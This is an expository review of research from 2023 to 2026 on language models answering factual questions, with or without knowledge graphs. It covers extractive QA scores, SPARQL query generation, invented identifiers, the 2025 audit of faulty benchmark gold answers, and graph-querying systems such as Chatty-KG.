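Nearly half of the stable cases in the answer-type sample are questions that ChatGPT got wrong in all three versions. It got 888 questions right in at least one version, and 66% of those right in all three.

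The detailed counts also show how much each kind of change lowered accuracy, assuming that the paper lists the three versions in the order in which it describes them. In the answer-type sample, accuracy was 54% on the original questions, 50% with spelling errors and 52% on the paraphrases. In the other sample, the figures were 59%, 54% and 57%. Spelling errors turned 140 right answers into wrong ones in the answer-type sample and 79 wrong answers into right ones. The changes in both directions show that much of the instability was ordinary variation between replies. However, more answers became wrong than became right, which shows that spelling errors caused a real drop of 4 or 5 points that the hand-made test was too small to detect.

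Tan and colleagues did not ask identical questions three times for comparison, but the February data provide a rough baseline. If "no answer" counts as wrong, ChatGPT's three replies to each unchanged QALD-9 question were all right or all wrong for 116 of 150 questions (77%), about the same as the 79% with misspellings and paraphrases. The questions and the way of reaching ChatGPT were different, so the comparison is only approximate, but it gives no reason to think that changing the wording made ChatGPT much less consistent.

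The team compared ChatGPT's 79% stability with 100% for graph QA systems, a figure they credited to Omar and colleagues, and suggested that the difference limits where ChatGPT is useful. The two numbers measure different things. Omar and colleagues had described KGQAn as consistent when a question was repeated word for word, but they expected it to fail on misspelled questions.

If misspellings do stop KGQAn from answering correctly, its stability in the March test would have been far below 100%. KGQAn answered 62 of the 150 QALD-9 questions. If a spelling error had broken every one of those answers, only the 88 questions it already failed would have counted as stable, which is 59%. On YAGO, where KGQAn answered 68 of 100 questions, the figure would have been 32%. These are worst cases, and nobody ran a graph QA system on the March variants, so KGQAn's stability could be anywhere between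 those figures and 100%.

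## Giving ChatGPT a passage, graph facts or a query to write, 2023 to 2024

The tests of February and March 2023 measured what ChatGPT could recall. Someone who has a source, such as a news article or a company's own graph, needs a system that finds the answer in that source and detects when it isn't there. In 2023 and 2024 several teams tested language models on this. Some put a passage or a set of triples into the prompt, and others had the model write a SPARQL query, which they ran on a graph.

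### Finding the answer in a passage

In *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Question Answering System*, Bahak, Taheri and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT answers questions about a passage. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, a paragraph and a question, and told it to reply with only the answer, not a full sentence. SQuAD 1.1 has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and SQuAD 2.0 adds more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't. NewsQA covers CNN stories, and PersianQuAD covers Persian Wikipedia. They compared the results with published scores of models trained for this task.

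| Dataset | ChatGPT, exact match | ChatGPT, "recall" | Trained model | Its exact match | Its "recall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 44.4 | 87 | LUKE | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 18.1 | 65 | Retro-Reader | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| NewsQA | 41.1 | 46.7 | BERT+ASGen | 54.7 | 64.5 |
| PersianQuAD | 41 | 55 | PersianQA | 78.8 | 83.0 |

On these datasets, precision and recall measure how many words the reply shares with the gold answer, rather than comparing lists of answers. The "recall" figures for the trained models are probably F1 scores, since researchers usually report exact match and F1 on these datasets. ChatGPT's F1 on SQuAD 1.1 was 67, so it probably trailed LUKE by 28 points rather than 8. ChatGPT's Persian "recall" of 55 is also an F1 score, since another table in the paper gives its recall as 65.

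Exact match gives a chatbot no credit for a correct answer that contains extra words. Suppose the question is who won Super Bowl 50, the gold answer is "Denver Broncos", and the reply is "The Denver Broncos won Super Bowl 50." After the usual clean-up, the reply has six words, two of them in the gold answer. Exact match is 0, precision is 33%, recall is 100% and F1 is 50%. The reply "Denver" would get a higher F1, 67%. LUKE and similar models avoid this problem because they mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage, so they cannot add words of their own.

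ChatGPT's scores on SQuAD 1.1 fit this pattern, with a recall of 87 and a precision of 62. The high recall suggests that much of the gap in exact match came from wording, though it does not prove that the replies were right, since copying out the whole paragraph would also give 100% recall. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), three language models used as judges gave higher scores than exact match or F1 on four other datasets.

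Some of ChatGPT's errors were real, however. In one sample question from Bahak and colleagues' paper, ChatGPT had to name the team that represented the NFC, one of American football's two conferences, at Super Bowl 50. It answered "Denver Broncos", although the paragraph names Denver as champion of the other conference.

ChatGPT came closest to a trained model on NewsQA, where long stories make the task hard for every system. Its score of 41.1 covers only questions whose answers all the human validators had confirmed, and its F1 over all NewsQA questions was 10.3. In Persian, its exact match was almost the same as in English, but its F1 was 12 points lower. It scored below a Persian model that had been trained on the same dataset.

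ChatGPT's F1 on SQuAD 1.1 was 67 with the passage and 1.9 without it. The lower score is too low to be a believable measure of ChatGPT's memory, since in the March test it had answered 44% of MKQA's general questions with no source. Some SQuAD questions make little sense without their paragraph, which could explain part of the drop. The prompt may also have been awkward, but Bahak and colleagues do not print the one they used for this condition.

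ChatGPT did worst on questions that began with "why" or "how". Bahak and colleagues attribute this to the causal understanding such questions demand. The scoring could also contribute, because the answer to a "why" question is often a clause that can be worded in many ways, while the answer to a "when" question is usually a date. In *Question*, Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024) found that all the models they tested, including those trained for the task, did relatively badly on "why" questions. The weakness is therefore not unique to ChatGPT, whether it lies in the models or in the scoring.

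### Questions the passage does not answer

A model that reads a passage can still hallucinate an answer the passage does not support. To test for this, Bahak and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5,598 NewsQA questions and told it to return "NONE" if the story held no answer. According to the validators, 486 of the questions (8.68%) definitely had none. The team write that ChatGPT still tried to answer these, but they do not say how often. The 8.68% is easy to mistake for a hallucination rate, but it is only the share of unanswerable questions.

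They also tried a remedy in which ChatGPT first said whether the paragraph contained the answer, and gave the answer only if it had said yes. They report that this two-step prompt worked better than a single question on SQuAD 2.0. Their own table has it the other way round:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 27 | 88 | 37 |
| One step | 62 | 87 | 67 |

The labels may be swapped, but correcting them would not be enough, because the one-step figures are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer. At least one row probably comes from the wrong dataset, so the experiment provides no usable evidence for the two-step prompt.

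Fischer and colleagues tested models on 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 questions, half of them unanswerable. They used one prompt, which told the models to reply "unanswerable" when a question could not be answered. They compared the models with RoBERTa, a small specialist model trained on SQuAD 2.0.

| Model | F1 on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions declined | F1 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.4 | 83.5% | 82.4 |
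| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 65.8 | 81.6% | 73.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70.0 | 49.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 80.8 | 13.7% | 47.2 |

The smaller Llama model almost matched RoBERTa when the passage contained the answer, but it rarely declined to answer when the passage didn't. The larger one declined unanswerable questions about as often as RoBERTa but did much worse on answerable ones, perhaps because it declined some of those too. GPT-4 Turbo had an exact match of 46.5%, below the 50% that a program would get by replying "unanswerable" to everything.

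The scoring makes these models look somewhat worse than they were. A model got no credit if it explained at length why a passage did not contain the answer, and the Llama models sometimes did this, even though the team trimmed their replies. GPT-4 Turbo kept to the format more reliably, so in most cases where it was marked as failing to decline, it had probably tried to answer the question.

RoBERTa also had the advantage of being tested on the dataset it was trained on. When Fischer and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of five other datasets, the larger Llama model beat all three trained models on three of the five. By late 2024, a general model with no training for the task could compete with trained models on unfamiliar text.

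### Putting triples in the prompt

A knowledge graph can supply the text too. Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, built a method called KAPING that does this in four steps:

1. Find the entities in the question, such as the musician Alex Chilton in "Where did Alex Chilton die?"
2. Fetch every triple attached to those entities and write each one out as text, for example "(Alex Chilton, place of death, New Orleans)".
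3. Turn the question and the triples into vectors with a ready-made sentence model, and keep the ten triples closest to the question.
4. Put those ten above the question in the prompt, with a line saying that they are facts that help to answer it.

The third step matters because entities can have many triples. For 27% of the questions in WebQSP, the set of Google queries, there were more than 1,000 triples.

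The team tested 11 language models, not including ChatGPT. The largest was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. As in the March test, a response counted as correct if it named any one gold answer. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy on WebQSP, with triples from two graphs, and on Mintaka, a set of more complex questions.

| | WebQSP, Freebase | WebQSP, Wikidata | Mintaka, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
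| No triples | 63.6% | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Ten random triples about the entities | 65.9% | 60.6% | 51.6% |
| Ten closest triples (KAPING) | 73.9% | 69.6% | 56.9% |
| Questions where those ten contained an answer | 60.6% | 64.4% | 25.4% |

GPT-3 gained ten points in the first column and almost nothing in the last. The bottom row largely explains the Mintaka result, since the ten triples held an answer to only a quarter of the questions. Only 40% of Mintaka's questions have an answer one step away from the entities they name. Including triples two steps away raised that to 62%, but the sentence model then had far more triples to sort through and found the right ones barely more often.

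Smaller models gained more. The weakest, with 0.8 billion parameters, rose from 7.0% to 34.7% on WebQSP when given Freebase triples, presumably because it had stored few facts.

Without knowledge graph triples in its prompt, GPT-3 answered that Chilton had died in a car accident in 1979. With the correct triples, it answered that he had died in New Orleans in 2010. When Baek and colleagues changed the place of death in the triples to Los Angeles, GPT-3 answered Los Angeles. In a test on a smaller GPT-3, accuracy was lower with triples that did not contain the answer than with no triples.

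The benchmarks also supplied KAPING with the entities in each question, which a real user would not have. When an automatic tool linked the entities on Mintaka instead, the share of questions with an answer among the fetched triples fell from 40% to 22%, so linking was still a hard part of the task.

ChatGPT can answer questions wrongly even when it is given all the facts it needs. In 2024, Avila, Vidal and colleagues, in *Experiments with text-to-SPARQL based on ChatGPT*, pasted an entire toy graph about people, pets and jobs into a conversation and asked 15 questions about it. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 10 right. It often reasoned along the right lines but reached the wrong conclusion, mainly on questions with arithmetic or comparisons, such as how many people there were. When they instead asked it for SPARQL queries and ran them on the graph, so that the database did the counting, 13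 of the 15 answers were right.

### Asking ChatGPT for the query

Wikidata is too large to fit in a prompt, unlike the graph Avila and colleagues used. In *Is GPT fit for KGQA?*, Klager and Polleres (2023) asked ChatGPT to write Wikidata queries for 44 questions, using a one-sentence request with no schema (the list of types and relations a graph uses) and no examples. They also asked it the same questions directly. Students had written 14 of the questions to be hard for ChatGPT, many about recent events, and the other 30 came from two older benchmarks.

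| Questions | Number | Right from memory | Valid queries | Queries with the right answer | Queries that returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' questions | 14 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| SimpleQuestions | 15 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| QALD-5 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 44 | 23 | 40 | 4 | 33 |

ChatGPT wrote correct SPARQL syntax in 40 of 44 cases, but only 4 queries found the right answer. When it answered from memory instead, it got 23 right. The one success among the students' questions, a query for the current US president, is weak evidence because the instructor chose it as one ChatGPT was known to translate correctly. Klager and Polleres suspect that such queries come from examples in the training text. Results also varied between runs, and in an earlier run on SimpleQuestions, none of the queries returned anything.

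Klager and Polleres blame the failures largely on wrong identifiers. Wikidata identifies Albert Einstein as Q937, for example, which a model cannot work out from the name and must have memorised. A query can also fail when its identifiers are correct. Asked how many people live on Earth, ChatGPT wrote a query that counted everything Wikidata classifies as a human. The result was 10,546,377, the number of people with an entry in the database.

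The models also wrote wrong queries for a graph with readable names. In *LLM-assisted Knowledge Graph Engineering* (2023), Meyer, Stadler and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a query on Mondial, a long-established geographical graph, to find the river that borders the most countries. Each model wrote five queries. All ten were valid, but none gave the right answer. When the team pasted a small graph of their own into the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 3 of 5 queries right and GPT-4 got 2.

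The obvious fix was to supply the schema, but large schemas were too long for the models of the time. Meyer and colleagues measured schemas in tokens, the word fragments that language models read. GPT-3.5 could handle 4,096 tokens and the largest GPT-4 32,768. Mondial's schema was 5,339 tokens long in its most compact form, and DBpedia's was 471,251.

### Invented identifiers

Antoniou and Bassiliades (2024), in *Utilizing LLMs and ontologies to query educational knowledge graphs*, show the failure most clearly. Their graph records which textbooks Greek university courses use. They gave ChatGPT-4 the web address of the schema and asked which modules used a certain book in 2022. ChatGPT did not open the address, and made up most of the relation names instead:

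| Name in ChatGPT's query | Name in the graph |
|---|---|
| `hasModule` | `hasModule` |
| `hasYear` | `year` |
| `usesBook` | `hasBook` |
| `bookCode` | `hasCode` |
| `partOfDepartment` | `hasCourse`, from department to course |
| `partOfUniversity` | `hasDepartment`, from university to department |

The query chained its six patterns correctly. All six names were sensible, but five were wrong, and two of those also had the direction reversed. Once the researchers pasted the schema into the prompt, they got correct queries for all 18 of their test questions, although they had to reword some. For instance, they had to explain that each module gets a new entry every year and only its title stays the same, a hint that only someone who knows the graph could have added.

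On Avila and colleagues' toy graph, ChatGPT's queries answered 13 questions correctly when the prompt included both the schema and the facts. With only the schema, the number fell to 11, mostly because the facts used relations that the schema did not define. With only the facts, it fell to 1, because ChatGPT got the relations' full addresses wrong. The one correct answer was an empty result for a question about Barack Obama, who is not in the graph.

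A later program, built to handle larger graphs, selects the relevant fragments, asks the model for five queries, runs them all and has the model choose the best. It got 13 of 15 questions right with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 14 with GPT-4 and 12 with GPT-4 Turbo. These differences are too small to show much about which model was better, but selecting fragments did not reduce accuracy compared with pasting in everything.

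A larger experiment confirms that the lookup matters more than the model. Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 25 worked examples and asked it for Wikidata queries. They compared three arrangements on QALD-10:

| Arrangement | Queries with an invented identifier | F1 of the answers |
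|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes identifiers from memory | 83.8% | 13.2 |
| A search supplies likely identifiers first | 11.4% | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o writes names and descriptions, and a program looks them up afterwards | 0.0% | 51.2 |

In the last arrangement, GPT-4o writes a query with placeholders and a description of each one, such as "Albert Einstein, German-born theoretical physicist". A program replaces each placeholder with the closest entry in its list. KGQAn had divided the work the same way.

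Sharma and colleagues count an identifier as invented if it is missing from the program's list, so a program that picks from that list will almost inevitably have a rate of zero invented identifiers. The list also appears to hold only identifiers from the dataset. If so, a real Wikidata identifier from outside it would count as invented, and 83.8% overstates how often GPT-4o made one up. The F1 scores don't depend on this definition, and they show a large gain from either kind of lookup. But an F1 of 51.2 with no invented identifiers means that many queries still used the wrong real identifiers or had the wrong structure.

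Newer models still make up identifiers when they have to produce them from memory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on matching phrases in medical notes to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. Both models produced codes that do not exist, even when the researchers marked the exact phrase to be coded. The rate of nonexistent codes reached 100% for the most difficult phrases but was lower overall.

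After 2024, the software around the model changed more than the model itself. Models can now read far longer prompts, and some systems let them explore a graph through repeated searches. Other systems limit the model's role. *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for biology databases that finds similar example queries and the relevant parts of the schema, and puts both in the prompt. A program then checks the model's query against the schema and returns any errors with suggested corrections. It usually takes no more than three rounds to get a query that runs. Meyer and colleagues had recommended much the same checks in 2023.

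SPARQL-LLM's F1 was up to 59% higher than the next-best system's in a 2025 competition, and it cost at most one cent per question. Smeros and colleagues caution that their check cannot guarantee that a query matches the user's question. The check would catch `usesBook`, but it would probably miss the query that counted the humans in Wikidata to find the Earth's population.

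## The 2025 audit of the benchmarks

The scores from 2023 and 2024 depend on the accuracy of the datasets' gold answers, which most teams did not check. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets by hand and judged only 57% correct on average. (KG-RAG systems fetch facts from a knowledge graph and give them to a language model.) The 16 datasets include almost all of those on which researchers had compared ChatGPT with graph QA systems.

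### How many gold answers held up

Two annotators who knew the field reviewed each question-answer pair separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the gold answer was correct, whether the question was clear and, where the dataset supplied a SPARQL query, whether the query matched the question. The table lists the datasets relevant to the 2023 comparisons. The last column gives the margin of sampling error for each figure.

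| Dataset | Pairs checked | Judged correct | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphQuestions | 60 | 70.00% | 58–82% |
| KQA Pro | 60 | 66.67% | 55–79% |
| QALD-9 | 60 | 61.67% | 49–74% |
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.00% | 42–62% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49.33% | 44–55% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 together | 60 | 38.34% | 26–51% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.00% | 18–42% |

The ranges come from the standard formula for a percentage p measured on n questions:

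margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 60 questions and p = 0.6, this gives 12 points either way. GrailQA is therefore clearly in worse shape than KQA Pro, but the gap between KQA Pro and QALD-9 could easily be chance. (The margin for QALD-9 is really closer to 10 points, because the 60 questions make up 40% of its test set.)

The formula does not allow for errors of judgement, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often their two annotators agreed before discussion. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. The rows of their table average 56%, and the film dataset MetaQA is given 20% in the table but 25% in the text. The 98.67% for FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, cannot come from a sample of 60, since 59 out of 60 is 98.33%. These problems do not change the overall finding.

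### Which faults hurt which kind of system

A graph QA system that queries the same graph the gold answers came from can repeat the benchmark makers' mistakes and still get full marks, while a chatbot that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong.

Some of the benchmark answers are wrong. For the question of when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, the answer in WebQSP is 1984, the year of his debut. He returned in 1995, but a chatbot or graph QA system that gives that date scores nothing. A graph QA system that makes the annotator's mistake, or learned it from similar training questions, gets the point, so wrong answers hurt the chatbot more.

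Another WebQSP question has an outdated gold answer. It asks who is president of Peru "now", and the gold answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. WebQSP's answers come from the last version of Freebase, dated August 2015. A graph QA system that queries that version has the same outdated facts, so the outdated answers count almost entirely against the chatbot. They would also count against a graph QA system that used a live graph such as Wikidata.

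Some benchmark questions have incomplete answers. One question in GrailQA is which fossil specimen dates from the Eocene, and the only accepted answer is *Darwinius masillae*. Many other specimens are also correct, and Zhang and colleagues suggest *Moeritherium lyonsi*. A query on Freebase returns the one specimen listed there, but a chatbot can name another correct one and be marked wrong.

Ambiguous questions hurt both kinds of system about equally, because both have to guess. For example, the George Wilson in "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could be a character in *The Great Gatsby*, one in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace*, or any of several athletes. Ambiguity about ranking can do more harm to a system that writes queries. *KGVoyager* (2026), which describes an agent that explores graphs, traces ten of the agent's failures to ambiguous questions. One question asks for the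 top five papers by number of methods used, but 4,482 papers tie at one method each.

Some benchmark questions are unanswerable. WebQSP includes "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?", which has no factual answer, so the score depends on whether a system happens to name something on the list of gold answers. A chatbot that suggests six attractions has a decent chance if any single match counts, but almost none under exact match. QALD-9-plus, an extended version of QALD-9, asks which state Butch Otter governs. He has left office and the question has no gold answer, so no system can get it right.

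Some faults affect knowledge graph systems but not a chatbot answering from memory. Many recent systems work on a small extract of Freebase made for each question, to avoid querying the whole graph. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) examines a widely used set of these extracts. For 71 WebQSP test questions (4.4%) and 683 ComplexWebQuestions test questions (19.3%), the extract does not lead to any gold answer. The extracts also leave out dates and numbers, which 10.3% of the WebQSP questions and 28.6% of the ComplexWebQuestions questions need for a condition such as "in 2011".

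On balance, the benchmarks' faults probably favoured graph QA systems in 2023, at least those that queried the matching graph. The graph QA system Pangu, for example, had an F1 of 81.7% on GrailQA. The auditors accepted 30% of the questions, and even with a perfect score on those, Pangu needed an average F1 of about 74% on the rest. It must often have matched gold answers that the auditors rejected. ChatGPT's 46.77% on the same dataset may therefore understate how often it was right, though nobody has rescored its replies against corrected answers.

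### The WebQSP puzzle

ChatGPT's results on WebQSP seem to point the other way. Tan and colleagues scored it 83.7% correct there in 2023, but the auditors accepted only 52% of the gold answers they sampled. Even if ChatGPT matched every gold answer the auditors would have accepted, it must also have matched about two-thirds of the faulty ones to reach 83.7%. On the same assumption, GPT-4, which scored 90.45%, must have matched 80% of them. If the true share of acceptable answers were ten points higher than in the sample, ChatGPT would still have needed to match more than half of the faulty ones.

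Lenient scoring explains much of this. A faulty gold list can still contain a right answer, and the 2023 scoring program gave full marks for one match anywhere in the reply. *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025) reports that 48.8% of WebQSP questions have two or more gold answers. The most extreme case in the audit, a question about "the book" written by Charles Darwin, has 153 gold answers, 94 of them distinct. The auditors rejected it as ambiguous and noisy, but a chatbot's reply would almost certainly match at least one of those answers.

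A long reply can also match a wrong gold answer by accident. WebQSP gives Lamar Odom as Khloé Kardashian's husband, although the couple divorced in 2016. An accurate reply that she "was married to Lamar Odom until 2016" passes because it contains his name. QALD-9-plus wrongly gives Chelsea Clinton, the daughter herself, as the answer to whom Bill Clinton's daughter married. Almost any correct reply would mention her and so pass. Developers of graph QA systems sometimes use generous scoring too. *RouterKGQA* (2026) reports that papers in the field are inconsistent in how they define Hits@1, one of their main measures.

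Tan and colleagues note that ChatGPT's training text also included Wikipedia, from which Freebase had taken many of its facts. The answers to WebQSP's Google queries tend to be well known, and plenty of text from before 2015 names Humala as Peru's president. Shared sources help explain why ChatGPT might give the same outdated answer as the benchmark, but not why it would match an annotator's mistake, such as giving the year 2005 as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis.

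The auditors' standard was also strict, or at least different from the makers' own. In *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) describe building WebQSP from WebQuestions, an older dataset whose answers came from paid online workers. In a sample of 50 questions, they found only 66% of the older answers completely right, compared with 94% when an expert labelled the same questions using their new method. They also dropped 18.5% of the older questions as unanswerable. The fall from 94% to the audit's 52% is far too large to be sampling error.

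Some of the problems come from the benchmarks' age. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which moved WebQSP to Wikidata, reports that the answers to most questions in Freebase benchmarks had changed over time. The teams also meant different things by "correct". Yih and colleagues told annotators to write the right query for each question, assuming that Freebase was complete and accurate, so the right query could still return a wrong answer if Freebase was missing a fact. Zhang and colleagues also marked questions down for being vague. For example, they object to a KQA Pro question about which city has a population of 6,690,432 (Dalian) because it names no year or country, though a reader who looked up the number would probably accept the answer.

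Lenient scoring and the strict audit could together explain most of the puzzle, because they apply to the same questions. The auditors reject a list of answers for one missing or outdated entry, while the scoring program accepts a reply if one entry matches. If so, the 83.7% is a fair measure of how often ChatGPT's reply overlapped with WebQSP's list, but not of how often the reply was true.

### Had the models seen the questions?

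ChatGPT might also have learned WebQSP's answers directly, because the dataset had been public since 2016. Only this would explain a match with an absurd answer like 2005. A simple test is whether a model repeats such mistakes, but Tan and colleagues did not report one.

The best evidence about graph benchmarks comes from models other than ChatGPT. In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) asked 11 open-weight models to write Wikidata queries for questions from QALD-9-plus, which belongs to a widely used series, and MCWQ, which few researchers use. They gave the models the question alone, the question with all the correct identifiers, or the question with those identifiers replaced with random numbers and no mention of Wikidata. The table shows the share of questions that two of the larger models answered correctly.

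| Model and test set | Bare question | Real identifiers | Disguised identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, QALD-9-plus | 1% | 56% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MCWQ | 0% | 15% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, QALD-9-plus | 3% | 40% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MCWQ | 0% | 10% | 1% |

Gashkov and colleagues attributed the gap between the two sets to memorisation. They also found real Wikidata identifiers in queries written for the disguised prompts, where nothing should have suggested them. Mistral-Large, the best model with real identifiers, made this error 32% of the time on QALD-9-plus and 2% of the time on MCWQ.

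The evidence that models memorised the test itself is weaker than it first appears. MCWQ questions often combine more conditions, so they may just be harder. Gashkov and colleagues reworded 140 of them with GPT-4o and saw no real improvement, which rules out clumsy phrasing but not difficulty. A model can also learn Wikidata's identifiers from Wikidata pages without having seen the test. A model that had memorised the test queries should have done better than 1% or 3% on the bare questions. The team suggests that models may need a strong cue to recall the queries, which is possible but hard to test.

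### A replacement built with a language model

Zhang and colleagues went on to build their own benchmark, KGQAGen-10k, on Wikidata. They began with 16,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of "vital articles" and made each question in four steps:

1. A program collects about 15 triples around the topic.
2. GPT-4.1 judges whether the triples can support a clear question that takes at least two hops. If they cannot, it names entities to explore, the program adds 10 to 15 triples for each, and GPT-4.1 judges again.
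3. Once there is enough material, GPT-4.1 writes the question, the answers, the triples that prove them and a SPARQL query.
4. The program runs the query on Wikidata. If the results differ from the proposed answers, a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, may revise the query up to three times. The program discards the question if the results still don't match.

This produced 15,451 questions, of which 10,787 remained after the last step. Each has a query that runs, so its answers can be updated when Wikidata changes. The team then checked 300 by hand, using the same procedure as in the audit, and accepted 289 (96.3%).

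The 11 failures show that running a query cannot catch every error. One question asks which architect of Costa Rica's national stadium also won several general elections. Its answer is Ricardo Jiménez Oreamuno, a politician who was not an architect. GPT-4.1 had made up the connection, and the query still returned his name. Two other questions contain their own answers. The paper is also inconsistent about how strict the final step was. The main text requires the query's results to equal the proposed answers, but according to the appendix, a single overlapping answer was enough.

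The 96.3% figure also comes from the people who built the benchmark, and they make mistakes too. When they explain one rejected question about owners of the Shroud of Turin, they call the House of Savoy an individual, although it is the dynasty the question asked for.

The team tested language models and graph-assisted systems on 1,079 of the questions. They scored each reply by exact match, then asked GPT-4o mini whether each reply that failed meant the same as the gold answer.

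| System | Exact match | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1, from memory | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| GCR, with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o | 49.4% | 59.0% |
| Think-on-Graph, with GPT-4o | 49.7% | 59.9% |
| Plan-on-Graph, with GPT-4o | 50.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, given the supporting triples | 82.5% | 84.9% |

GCR restricts a model's reasoning to paths that exist in the graph. The three graph-assisted systems beat GPT-4o alone by only 4 to 6 points, and GPT-4.1, a newer model with no graph, came within about 3 points of the best of them. With 1,079 questions, a 3-point gap could be due to chance. GPT-4o gained about 30 points on the second measure when the team gave it the right triples, so finding the facts was the main difficulty.

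The benchmark may be somewhat biased against models that answer from memory, because GPT-4.1 was told to avoid writing questions that general knowledge alone could answer and was then tested on the questions it wrote. FreebaseQA has the opposite problem. It had the cleanest gold answers in the audit, but GPT-4o got 90.4% of its questions right by exact match without a graph, so it is of little use for measuring what a graph adds.

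### Benchmarks in 2026

Zhang and colleagues published the audit at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025 and counted about 30 recent papers that relied on WebQSP or ComplexWebQuestions. Developers have kept using both. *TRACE* (2026) calls WebQSP "a rigorous testbed", and *CacheRAG* (2026) reports a new best score on it, 84.0% compared with 82.1%. That lead amounts to about 31 of the 1,639 test questions, almost 800 of which are flawed if the auditors are right.

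Makers of new benchmarks have been more careful. *GraphWalker* (2026) reports a manual check of whether each sampled question can be answered from its path in the graph, whether the answer is consistent with that path, and whether the wording gives the answer away. It also compares its synthetic questions with all 3,531 test questions in ComplexWebQuestions to look for overlap in the paths.

Seven experienced annotators, two to each subject area, checked the questions in *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test that combines looking up facts with calculation. Stale or wrong data in the knowledge graph caused 35% of the errors they found, mostly in company filings whose figures change every quarter. Ambiguous descriptions caused 28%, and details made up by the language model caused 22%. Generating questions from an up-to-date graph doesn't remove the faults that the 2025 auditors found.

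Gold queries can also stop working. *GGC* (2026), which presents a method for correcting queries, excludes 43 of the 513 test questions in SciQA, a benchmark about scientific papers, because their gold queries could not be run. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026) describes a fuller repair of a benchmark on the publication database DBLP. It replaces 122 queries that merely returned the entity they were given, uses the model Claude to rewrite the questions, and adds the person's identifier where an author's name was ambiguous. The paper also announces plans to release scripts that rebuild the exact copy of the graph, so that others can run the same queries on the same data.

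Rewording the questions is not enough by itself. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) is a similar audit of benchmarks for SQL, the standard language for querying tables. It found that after the makers of Spider 2.0 revised 71 of 121 questions, the share of faulty examples fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%, and the revisions introduced new errors in six examples. In one case the question asked for the percentage of fatalities among motorcyclists with and without helmets, but the gold query calculated fatalities per collision and multiplied by 100, an error that no change to the question could have fixed.

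## Language models that query the graph themselves, 2025 to 2026

The question answering systems of 2025 and 2026 combine the two approaches that researchers had compared in 2023. A language model interprets the question and finds the matching entities and relations, a database engine runs the query, and the answer comes from the graph. KGQAn had already divided the work this way, using small models trained for the purpose. Most of the newer systems use a general model such as GPT-4o, with no extra training. They differ mainly in how much freedom the model has. In Chatty-KG it performs set tasks within a fixed procedure, while in KGVoyager and GRASP it is an agent that chooses its own next step.

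### Chatty-KG's agents and their checks

The four researchers behind the February 2023 comparison later built the chatbot they had proposed there, with two colleagues. *Chatty-KG* (Omar, Orogat and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that calls a language model several times for each question, with a narrow task each time. The paper uses the word "agent" for each part of the program that makes a call, though most of these parts have little to decide. A user might ask who wrote Harry Potter and then follow up with, "When was its first movie released?"

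1. The classifier agent decides whether the question makes sense on its own. This one doesn't, because of "its".
2. The rephraser agent uses the conversation so far to rewrite it as "When was the first Harry Potter movie released?"
3. Another agent writes the question as triple patterns in ordinary words, as KGQAn did, with a variable for the unknown.
4. The matching agent does the linking. A program asks the endpoint for up to 600 entities whose labels contain words from the name, and the model picks one. The program then fetches the relations attached to that entity and ranks them by how close their names are to the question's wording.
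5. A program combines the results into up to 40 candidate queries. The model picks the relations that suit the question, and the program runs only queries that use at least one of them, usually one to three.

After each of the last three steps, a small program checks the model's output and, if something is wrong, makes it try again, up to three times. Every triple pattern must have all three parts, at least one must name an entity, and there must be an unknown unless the question is yes-or-no. The model's chosen entity and relations must be on the lists from the graph. This rule prevents invented identifiers, which had ruined many of ChatGPT's early queries.

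None of the checks tests meaning. The paper's pattern for the Harry Potter question, (Harry Potter, released, year), omits "first movie" but would still pass. Asked how many grandchildren Jacques Cousteau had, Chatty-KG chose the relation `relative` when it needed `child`.

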